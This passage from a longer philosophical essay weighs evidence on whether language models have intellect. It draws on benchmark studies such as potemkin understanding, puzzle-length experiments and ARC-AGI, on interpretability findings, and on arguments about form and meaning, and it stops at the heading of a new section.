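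*Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024), by Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, describes two ways of judging machines unfairly by human standards. One is to assume that a machine lacks a competence whenever it fails a task that would reveal the competence in people. A model that wrongly calls a sentence ungrammatical may know the grammar but be bad at answering questions about it. The experimenter can check by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. The other mistake is to dismiss a machine's success because it didn't succeed the way people do. Bonard finds a similar mistake in an argument by Landgrebe and Smith. They say that people can learn a language only because they already know a good deal about objects, processes and categories, and that a language model starts with no such knowledge. Bonard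 replies that the model might acquire this knowledge during training, even if a child needs it beforehand.

These warnings can be abused, because someone can always blame a failure on an unidentified side constraint. A defender of the machine should have to name the constraint and show that the failures disappear without it.

### Defining a concept and using it

An economics exam contains only a few of the questions that an examiner could ask, yet a student who does well probably understands the subject. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain this by saying that people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few good questions can rule out the usual mistakes. Let f\* be the correct interpretation of a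 concept and F the set of interpretations that people actually have. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions S for which

if f is in F and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

The rule can fail for a machine, because a machine's interpretation need not be in F. It might answer every question in S correctly and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of Russian legend. In one of their examples, the language model GPT-4o correctly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

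"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model first defined a concept, then had to recognise examples of it, produce new ones on request, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When the definition was correct, the failure rate was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for both producing and editing them.

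Random guessing would get half of the recognition questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues double the error rate to make guessing score 1. The first of those figures, 0.55, therefore means that the models answered 27.5% of these questions wrongly.

They also say that people would not combine right and wrong answers in this way, but they support this with examples rather than a comparison group of people who took the same test, and most teachers have met students who can recite a definition but not apply it. Some of the material was also open to dispute. Experts decided which biases appeared in posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and someone who can define a bias might well disagree with an expert about such a post. The models may have failed at rhyme because they process written fragments of words and never hear them, but they also failed at game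 theory, where that explanation doesn't apply.

A further test avoids most disputes about the right answer. The experimenters asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate query whether its answer fitted the concept. On the same doubled scale, GPT-4o scored 0.64, meaning it contradicted itself about a third of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, scored 0.03. So even then, this kind of incoherence was not common to all language models. All of these models are now nearly two years old or older, and their successors may fail at different rates.

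The experiment shows most clearly that a correct definition of a concept is weak evidence that these models can use it. They defined almost every concept correctly, whether or not they could use it. In a person, a correct definition would be much stronger evidence, because people who cannot use a concept seldom define it well. The experiment does not settle whether the models had no grasp of the concepts or an uneven one. A capacity-first philosopher would expect this pattern from something without an intellect, while a degree-first philosopher would expect it from something with modest intelligence.

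### Puzzles that get longer

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on four puzzles, making each one longer while keeping its rules fixed. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks, and crossing a river in a small boat. The researchers ran 25 trials for each model and puzzle size.

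Models that reason at length before answering did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, all of them failed almost every time. Near that size, the reasoning models also wrote shorter chains of reasoning, although they were far from their length limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, but it failed a river crossing that needs only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of larger river crossings, which would mean the model depended on having seen similar solutions.

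Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that many of these failures came from the experiment's design. (The AI model Claude Opus did most of the writing.) The larger river-crossing puzzles used a boat that held three people, which makes them unsolvable with six or more pairs of travellers, yet the experimenters marked models wrong for not solving them. Lawsen also estimated that each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so the 32,767 moves needed for fifteen disks would take about 328,000. The output limits he considered were 64,000 and 100,000 tokens. When he asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, several models solved the fifteen-disk puzzle, though he ran only a few trials.

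The limit on length does not explain the earlier failures. Nine disks need 511 moves, or about 5,000 tokens, which is well within the output limit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even when the model had to give only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so that length couldn't matter, it began to fail at around eight disks. When given only solvable river crossings, it reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The objection about impossible puzzles was therefore right, but length explained only part of the trouble with Hanoi.

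Shojaee and colleagues also gave models the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, but the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers counted this as a further weakness in reasoning. But if the models had failed because they lacked the method, supplying it should have helped, so the result suggests that they went wrong in carrying it out.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, developed this explanation in detail. They propose that a model pays slightly too much or too little attention to each token, and that these small errors build up until one of them tips the model into a wrong answer. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers. One is a noise rate r, and the other is roughly the number of wrong answers that compete with the right one. When the second number is 2, the formula reduces to

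accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)), where c is the length of the task.

If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 steps, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. On a graph this looks like a collapse, although nothing about the system changes between 50 steps and 400.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts, three models and eight tasks. For the Tower of Hanoi, they supplied an explicit rule for every move and scrambled the labels on the disks so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy still fell with length, close to the predicted curve. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but it fitted when they made the model follow one fixed procedure. They suspect the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. If so, it had several partial abilities to add, rather than the single ability a schoolchild has.

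The Tower of Hanoi results are therefore more like the sentence about the rat than like Clever Hans. The models probably knew the method but could not apply it for long without making a mistake. As the formula shows, a steady build-up of small errors can produce a sudden drop in performance. This undermines an assumption behind a larger study, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026), that genuine reasoning should get worse gradually as puzzles grow and that reliance on rough patterns should produce a sudden drop.

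Their scores are still useful, because they tested newer models on nine kinds of puzzle, including three of the original four. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% overall and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%, and both did well on river crossings. The average across models fell most steeply between the third and fourth levels of difficulty, and nearly all of the models failed at Sudoku. Scores on other hard puzzles rose within months. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that three leading models solved none of 200 extremely hard Sudokus in April 2026. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 27 of 50. On 14 of the 23 it missed, it reached the limit on how much it could write, which may be why it failed them.

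### Skill and the ability to acquire it

All these experiments measure what a machine can do after it has been trained. François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that this is the wrong thing to measure. With enough training data, or enough knowledge built in by its makers, a system can reach almost any level of skill at a given task. Its skill may then reflect the work of the people who prepared it, as a chess program's does. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed.

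In simplified form, his measure is

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × D / (P + E)].

- Skill is the level that the system reaches on the task.
- D is the difficulty of generalising, meaning how much of the solution nobody could work out from the training examples alone.
- P stands for priors, the part of the solution that the system already had before it began.
- E stands for experience, the relevant new information that it received while learning.

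Chollet expresses D, P and E as shares of the information in the shortest program that solves the task, so his measure, like Legg and Hutter's, can't be computed exactly. But he gives an agent less credit for skills it had from the start, while Legg and Hutter give full credit for them.

Suppose two systems reach a skill of 0.8 on a task whose shortest solution contains 100 bits of information. Both begin with 20 of those bits, so P is 0.2. D is 0.5 for both. System A learns from three examples, each of which gives it 20 new bits, for a total of 60, so E is 0.6. System B needs a million examples and retains so little from each one that the same information still counts as new when it appears again. If it receives an average of 0.02 new bits per example, the total is 20,000 bits and E is 200.

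| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 3 | 1,000,000 |
| Skill | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P + E | 0.2 + 0.6 | 0.2 + 200 |
| Result | 0.5 | about 0.002 |

The systems would rank equally on an ordinary test, but A is about 250 times as intelligent on Chollet's measure. The gap would be wider if some of B's million examples closely resembled the test questions, because that would lower D for B.

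However, the result depends on when we start counting the learning. Suppose we start only after B's training and treat everything it knows as priors. It then has the whole solution, so P is 1, and it needs no more experience, so E is 0. If D stays the same, B's result rises from 0.002 to 0.4, although the system has not changed. This is a serious problem when measuring language models, which have already had more training than any human and may then learn a new task from three examples. It also arises for people, because evolution shaped the human brain long before anyone's first lesson.

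Chollet's practical answer was to choose tasks that require only what he called core knowledge, such as the ideas of an object, a number, a simple shape and a goal. People have these from early childhood, so nobody has much of an advantage on such a test. He also kept some tasks secret so engineers couldn't prepare their systems for them.

### Three versions of one test

Chollet built a test on these principles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising earlier rules should help little.

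A second version, in 2025, used the same format with harder rules. The third, released in March 2026, consists of games without instructions, so the player must discover by acting how the game works and what counts as winning. According to the *Leaderboard* page of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, the first two versions measured "passive fluid intelligence", while the third requires a system to adapt as it goes.

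| Version | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 64% on average | about 20% in 2020; 75.7% and 87.5% in December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | about 60% on average | 24.03% in the 2025 contest; 91.25% in the 2026 contest |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | able to solve every game | 62.7% and 99.9% in September 2026; 100% by December 2026 |

The human averages don't show how people differed on individual puzzles. *H-ARC* (2024), by Solim LeGris and colleagues, tested over 1,700 people on the first version of ARC and found that on nearly every puzzle, some people succeeded and others failed. People and machines have often worked on different sets of puzzles, so the comparison between them is only rough.

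Language models scored poorly on the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark for five years, even as they grew enormously. Then a preview of OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 87.5% when it could use a great deal of computing power. The earlier low scores were evidence that those models relied heavily on what they had seen before and, by the same reasoning, o3's success was evidence that it relied on this less.

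The strength of that evidence depends on what simpler systems can do. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small, initially untrained network that learned from the puzzles themselves in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. It scored 44% on the public puzzles of the first version but only 7% on the second version. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program without a neural network that scored 13.33% on the public puzzles of the second version, at a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Few people would credit either program with an intellect, so a score of 40% on the first version is very weak evidence of one. We can infer much less from these results about a score of 90%.

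The second version was beaten more publicly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles in the contest that ended this December. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the test as an offline evaluation on hidden puzzles, so his system could not look anything up or send the work to a larger model.

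*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how another entry worked. Several copies of an open language model wrote and tested small programs to turn one grid into the other, and another stage then inspected and revised the results. The entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many separate design and training choices rather than a single idea. On Chollet's measure, some of this success belongs to the engineers, who had spent years learning the format and could build that knowledge into the system. But the rules of the hidden puzzles were still new to the system, and it had to find each one from a few examples, so it had a real ability to acquire small skills within that familiar format.

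On ARC-AGI-3, the test setup turned out to matter as much as the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly under the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after each move. Its score tripled when OpenAI let it keep that reasoning and condense it when it grew too long. The later GPT-6 Astra gained proportionally less from a similar change. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when it could also reuse its earlier reasoning. It would be wrong to read the lower score as a measure of the model's competence, because the setup kept the model from using reasoning it had already done.

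A different arrangement can raise a model's score without removing a side constraint. The chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. Letting a model keep its own reasoning gives it no new knowledge about games, but a more elaborate system may supply methods that the model would not have found. The competence then belongs to the model and the system together. This fits Barack and Jaegle's view that people also owe their intelligence partly to their tools.

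Astra also learned quickly. On 96% of levels it used fewer actions than the median person ARC Prize tested. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand and used them to plan. A lookup table could not do this in a game it had never seen, and neither could a system that needed thousands of attempts to learn each new rule. Of all the ARC results, this is the strongest evidence of a general ability to learn. But the count of actions starts when the game starts, so it leaves out everything Astra learned in training, just as the human count leaves out childhood, and Astra's training was far larger.

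### Whether learning efficiency measures the capacity

Chollet's measure and Kenny's idea of the mind as a capacity to acquire abilities both attach more importance to learning than to what has already been learned. But Kenny's capacity is something a being has or lacks, while Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns. A slow pupil and a quick one can both learn French. Similarly, if System B from the worked example learns a skill at all, it can acquire that skill, whether its result is 0.5 or 0.002. A higher result means that it learns better, so the measure gives a degree of performance at learning.

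Ng, who puts degree first, makes a similar division. He separates what a system can do at a given time from its ability to become competent at new things, and he places Chollet's measure in the second category. On his definition, a model with fixed settings may still be intelligent even though it cannot learn. Kenny, by contrast, would say that a newborn already has the capacity that matters, though it can do almost nothing yet.

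If learning some new skill were enough for the capacity Kenny describes, Vakde's 67-cent network would have it, at least for coloured grids. It might do better on Chollet's measure than a large language model, because it started with so little. The network learns only one kind of thing, whereas Chollet's measure averages over a range of tasks. But somebody must choose that range, and the formula doesn't specify how wide it must be before learning amounts to having an intellect. Kenny required that the learner be able to use symbols to which its own activity gives meaning. Astra's invention of a shorthand for its games is relevant here, but an efficiency score can't show whether the shorthand means anything to Astra.

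Efficient learning is still better evidence of the capacity than skill is. A system without understanding is less likely to learn a new rule from three examples than from a million, because three examples give it little to copy. How much less likely depends on its earlier training, which for a language model may include many similar rules.

It also matters whether the learner retains what it learns. Someone who has learned English still knows it the next morning, and the abilities Kenny describes last in the same way. In ARC-AGI-3, a model learns the rules of a game by writing them into its notes and its record of earlier reasoning, while the network itself stays the same. If someone deletes the record, the model has to relearn the game from the beginning. A person with severe amnesia is in a similar position. We do not say she has no mind, but we know she once learned things that stayed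 with her.

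## What a system's internal workings can show

Conversation and experiments like these show only what a system does. If Block is right that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation while only one of them is intelligent, they must differ in how they produce their behaviour.

ELIZA persuaded some of its users that it understood them, but inspecting the program settled the question. Bonard points out that anyone who reads its 200 lines of code can see the tricks. He doubted that researchers could analyse a modern neural network in the same way. The network's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, not from rules that someone wrote, and a person could list all the numbers without learning how the network answers a question about Texas.

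Interpretability researchers study a machine's internal workings, which in Kenny's terms are the vehicle of its abilities, and try to match them with the exercise of those abilities.

### What each side expects to find

Someone who thinks that a language model has no intellect may expect to find stored answers inside it, as in Block's machine, or shallow statistical rules. After "The best pet is a", the model might write "dog" because that word most often came next in its training text. A program could use stored answers or rules like this without keeping track of what the text is about. Someone who thinks that the model understands will expect to find that it reaches its answers by combining internal states that stand for things, such as dogs or Texas.

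Philosophers who share a view of intelligence can still differ in these expectations. A degree-first philosopher who cares only about performance can ignore a system's internal workings, but one who wants to exclude the lookup table has to find what distinguishes it from an intelligent system in those workings. A capacity-first philosopher could take a network's reasoning with internal representations as evidence that it has an intellect, or could agree with Feser that nothing inside a computer would be evidence of one.

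### Following a network to its answer

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer. Researchers look for *features*, patterns in these numbers that correspond to something recognisable. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active when the Golden Gate Bridge is mentioned in English or other languages, or shown in pictures.

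That is only a correlation, and the model might not use the feature. Researchers at Anthropic tested this by intervening, as Pfungst did with the horse, but inside the model. When they set the feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced whole chains of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable substitute for part of the network, which had 30 million features, and used it to map which features promoted which others as the model answered a prompt. Then they tested the map by intervening on the original model.

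In one case the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it gave "Austin". The map showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". If Texas is a real step, changing it should change the answer, so Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found by running the same sentence about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised the answer, there would have been no middle step to replace. The map also showed a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route, so the model was partly relying on association.

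A language model writes one word at a time, but it can plan a rhyme before it starts the line. Given a first line of verse ending in "grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Claude wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the same point, and Claude ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. They found features for upcoming rhymes in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some of the plans.

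In the third case, the model added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the total at somewhere near 92. In parallel, another group used the last digits to determine that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. None of the features active during the calculation corresponded to carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to do them.

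A model's account of its own reasoning is therefore weak evidence of how it reasons. But an unreliable account doesn't show that the model has no intellect. Most fluent English speakers can't state the grammatical rules they follow, and some would state a rule that they break. Adler called a computer's thought counterfeit because the computer doesn't know it is thinking, so he might have treated the unreliable account as stronger evidence against intellect.

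The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication is the volume number plus 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. So the model uses its addition table when a text calls for a sum, even if there is no plus sign. The table consists of stored answers, as does a schoolchild's knowledge that 6 + 9 is 15.

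These cases show that such processes occur, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues say their maps gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published were successes, and the readable substitute only approximates the original network.

### From stored answers to a rule

Beckmann and Queloz use such findings to sort understanding into three levels. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects connect.

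At the first level, which they call conceptual understanding, a single internal state links many descriptions of one thing, as the Golden Gate feature does. At the second level, understanding of the state of the world, the model links these internal states into facts and, in some cases, updates them. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being given the rules or shown a board. Discs often change colour during a game, so the move that placed a disc doesn't reveal its present colour. Yet researchers could read the colour of nearly every square from the network's internal numbers. When they altered the internal record of a disc, the network chose moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one.

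At the third level, principled understanding, the model has found a rule that covers many facts. In the clearest case, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer network to add numbers on a loop of 113, as a clock adds hours on a loop of 12. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which goes once round the loop and leaves 13. The network first memorised its training examples, getting those right and nearly everything else wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get new sums right too, and soon its accuracy on them was close to 100%.

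The researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as rotations. It turned each number into an angle, added the angles, and gave each possible answer c the score

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), summed over several values of k.

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and k is how many times faster a wheel turns than the basic one. Going once round the loop changes nothing, so the network never has to subtract 113. But one wheel is not precise enough, because neighbouring answers get nearly the same score. The network used five. Two are enough to show the idea, here with k = 1 and k = 20, values chosen for illustration:

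| Possible answer to 55 + 71 | Slow wheel (k = 1) | Fast wheel (k = 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

The slow wheel hardly separates 13 from 14, and the fast wheel hardly separates 13 from 30, but the total picks out 13.

This is a small-scale example of Block's argument. The network answered its training examples correctly both when it had memorised them and when it had a general method, so nobody could have told from those answers which it was using. New sums did reveal the difference, but they would not do so for a table that covered every case. The change was also less sudden than it appeared. The researchers disabled parts of the network at various points in training and found that the general method had formed gradually while the network still relied on memory. Accuracy on new sums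 jumped as the memorised answers faded.

Beckmann and Queloz say that the finished network meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding. That seems generous, since a pocket calculator also applies a general method of addition and works for sums it has never done before. The network did learn its method, while engineers supplied the calculator's, but almost no one would call a machine that can only add modulo 113 an intellect. A degree-first philosopher will say that its range is tiny, while a capacity-first philosopher can say that containing a rule is far from having a mind that grasps it.

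Large models are harder to place on this scale. Beckmann and Queloz call them a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel without much central control, some of them general and others little better than a lookup table. They describe a study by Merullo and colleagues (2025) that partly separated the two kinds. When the researchers removed the parts of a model that mattered for only a few inputs, the model lost much of its ability to recite texts and recall facts but largely kept its ability to reason logically. Stored answers therefore don't explain everything the model does. But nothing in this mix of mechanisms obviously corresponds to an intellect understood as a single power.

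Most of these mechanisms are also fixed once training ends, whereas Kenny's capacity is for acquiring new abilities. One of the simplest known mechanisms, the *induction head*, comes slightly closer. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever followed it. If "Michael Jordan" appeared earlier on a page, the mechanism makes "Jordan" likely after the next "Michael". It works equally well for random strings that are new to the model, so it lets the model pick up a pattern during a conversation, which is a very modest kind of learning.

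### Good predictions without the law of gravitation

Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, and could predict their positions, long before Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a law of gravitation. According to that law, the force between two bodies is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learned to predict orbits would get as far as Newton.

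Researchers trained a network of the same type as a language model on ten million simulated solar systems, giving it only the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. On systems it had not seen, its predictions scored above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet. If the network had already been using Newton's law, it should have needed only a few examples to learn this.

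It did badly, even on our own solar system. Vafa and colleagues repeated the exercise with about 10,000 simulated systems and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best fitted the network's answers. They did this for five samples and got five different laws, all nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), so distance did not affect it. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from the answers of a simple program that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

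A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so the network could not have worked out the mass from the orbit. To make the test fair, Vafa and colleagues included two known forces from each test system in the extra training, so that only the distance still varied within any one system. The network still failed, and they concluded that it had learned a patchwork of rules that worked for predicting positions and little else.

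In a smaller test, three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were given a planet's path and ten values of the force, without being told what the values measured. They mostly did badly at filling in the remaining values. They could presumably have recited Newton's law, so they resemble the models that could define concepts but couldn't use them. But all three are well behind current models.

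Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on Othello made little use of the full board when they learned new tasks. The boards they reconstructed were often wrong but had the same legal moves as the right ones. This is compatible with the finding that Othello-GPT contains a record of the board and uses it to choose moves, because a network can use a record for one task without being able to use it for others. Descartes called reason a universal instrument, and by that standard it matters a great deal whether the network can use what it has for other tasks. The results on this were mixed. When trained to say which side had more discs, a network that had already learned Othello was right about 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from nothing.

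Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with orbits partly to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each as a separate symbol, so the network started with no information about which intervals were close together. Its internal map of space was still poor after training, and without good distances it could hardly have learned a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues gave their own networks continuous coordinates, added noise during training to make them more stable, and varied how many past positions the networks could use.

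They then tried to read from the network's internal numbers both the force on the planet, which Newton would have used, and the shape of its elliptical orbit, which Kepler would have used. A score of 1 means a perfect reading.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network carried information about the ellipse when it had a long record of the orbit, and about the force when it had a short one. The version with the long record also predicted better. Fitting an ellipse to an orbit one has never seen before is a general method, so Liu and colleagues understate what this version did when they say it was in effect memorising.

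Their evidence is weaker than the evidence about Dallas, because they read the network's states without changing them. Every planet in their simplified simulation also circles the same sun, so the force per unit of mass depends only on a planet's position, and a network might carry that information without using it as a force. Still, the experiment shows that modest changes in design can alter what a network represents. Vafa and colleagues found a failure in one network trained in one way, so we can't infer that networks of this type are unable to represent forces.

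Such an inability also wouldn't show that a machine has no intellect, since Kepler didn't have the law of gravitation either. The first network's use of a different law for each sample counts more heavily against it, because a person who had settled on a wrong law would probably have applied it consistently.

### Whether the inside should decide

In 2023, Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4 a range of tasks, many modelled on psychological tests, and reported "sparks" of general intelligence. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, argues that they should have looked for intelligence in how the model does the tasks rather than in its performance. When a child passes such a test, or a crow bends a straw to fish food out of a bottle, we take the behaviour as intelligent partly because we know that their brains resemble ours in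 relevant ways. We have no such knowledge about a language model, and because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing, imitation is a serious possibility.

Bonard takes the opposite view, since nobody has to understand the brain to know that people communicate. Grzankowski can answer that we don't need to understand another person's brain as long as we know it is like our own. But people credited one another with thought long before they knew what brains do. Aristotle believed that the brain cools the blood, yet he never doubted that other people could think. He relied on outward similarities between people, including their behaviour.

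So evidence from inside a system isn't always necessary, but when another explanation of the behaviour is likely, it can be far stronger than more evidence from behaviour. Before the intervention, the answer "Austin" was about as probable if the model was recalling a stored sentence as if it was reasoning in two steps. The switch to "Sacramento" was very improbable if it was recalling a stored sentence, and exactly what we would expect if it was reasoning in two steps. The experiment cannot show whether two such steps amount to thinking. To answer that, we need a theory of what thinking requires, and Grzankowski admits he has only part of one.

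He holds that a thinking system must handle its symbols at least partly *because of what they mean*. His example of a system that doesn't is an imaginary octopus, invented by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, that taps a telegraph cable between two castaways. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to reply in place of either, but it doesn't know that the signals are about coconuts or anything else.

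It is hard to see how a meaning could make anything happen. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the example of a soprano who sings a word for love and shatters a glass. The pitch breaks the glass, and the word could have meant anything. His solution, which Grzankowski adopts, has three steps:

1. An internal state reliably goes with some feature of the surroundings, as a state in an animal's brain might go with fruit hanging overhead.
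2. Learning connects that state to an action, such as reaching up, because the state goes with the fruit and reaching then pays off.
3. The state now represents fruit, and what it represents helps to explain why it causes reaching.

An engineer could wire a thermostat so that a bending strip of metal turns on the heating, but then the meaning of the bending comes from the engineer. When a system learns the connection itself, Grzankowski sees the beginnings of a meaning that belongs to the system. This is close to the condition Kenny placed on having a mind.

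The Texas features seem to fit Dretske's account. They are active on text about Texas, and training connected them to outputs such as "Austin" because that improved the model's predictions. But they may represent only a pattern in what people write, since the model has no direct experience of Texas and was trained to predict text. On the other hand, people wrote most of that text about the real Texas, and someone who has only read about a place can still think about it. Dretske's account leaves open how indirect the connection may be, so an opponent can accept every step of it and still deny that the model can think about Texas.

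### Form and meaning

Many opponents, including Feser, would say that none of this could matter, because a computer responds only to the form of symbols and not to their meaning. Searle's Chinese Room is meant to illustrate the same point.

"Responds only to form" can mean two things. It might mean that a model reacts to the shapes of particular words, as ELIZA does to "father". Feser's example of a program that tracks the word "love" without grasping the concept suggests this reading. In this sense, the claim is no longer true. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three questions used different words, and the Chinese one a different script, but largely the same features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English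 prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. Anthropic describes this as evidence of "a shared abstract space where meanings exist".

Feser need not accept that description. He can say that the features are themselves just numbers in a circuit, and that the circuit responds to voltages, whatever anyone takes them to mean. This is the second reading, on which the claim is true of every computer. It is also true of neurons. A neuron fires when chemical signals push its voltage past a threshold, and it would fire in exactly the same way if those signals had nothing to do with mathematics or love. The argument can therefore run as follows:

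1. Whatever responds only to physical properties does not grasp meanings.
2. Each step in a brain, like each step in a computer, responds only to physical properties.
3. So a brain does not grasp meanings, and neither does a computer.

Anyone who thinks that people understand things by means of their brains has to reject the first premise. They will probably say that a system can grasp a meaning even if none of its parts does, and Dretske's account is one attempt to explain how. But then the premise can't be used against computers either. Brains and computers may still differ in some other way that matters, but the difference would have to be in what their physical processes do, and research on the internal workings of networks would bear on that.

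The alternative is to accept the conclusion about brains and say that human thought is more than neural activity. The Feser reader who said that human beings have built-in powers took this view. If it is right, a matching description of neurons doesn't count against human thought, because it leaves out the part that understands.

This reply is consistent, but it assumes that no arrangement of neurons is enough for understanding, and the same claim about circuits is what's in dispute. It also assumes that people have something further that *is* sensitive to meanings, and that machines don't. The argument about form proves none of this. Another reader asked how people learn what words mean, given that a child learning to talk has only sounds and other people's behaviour to go on. Saying that the child has an immaterial intellect names whatever makes the difference but doesn't explain how the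 child gets from the sounds to the meaning.

If the further element changes what people say, the neurons that move the tongue must at some point behave in a way that their physical inputs don't explain, and neuroscientists could in principle look for the gap. If it changes nothing, people would say the same things about love and mathematics without it, so what they say is no evidence that they have it. Followers of Aristotle and Aquinas would reject this choice. They hold that the soul is the form of a living body, which makes the matter a human being, so it doesn't push neurons about from outside. This avoids the difficulty, but it also means that nobody should expect to find the form as a separate ingredient by examining a brain. Failing to find one in a network is then no evidence that the network lacks one, and the case against the machine has to depend on the claim that artefacts cannot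 have forms of this kind.

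## What rising benchmark scores can show

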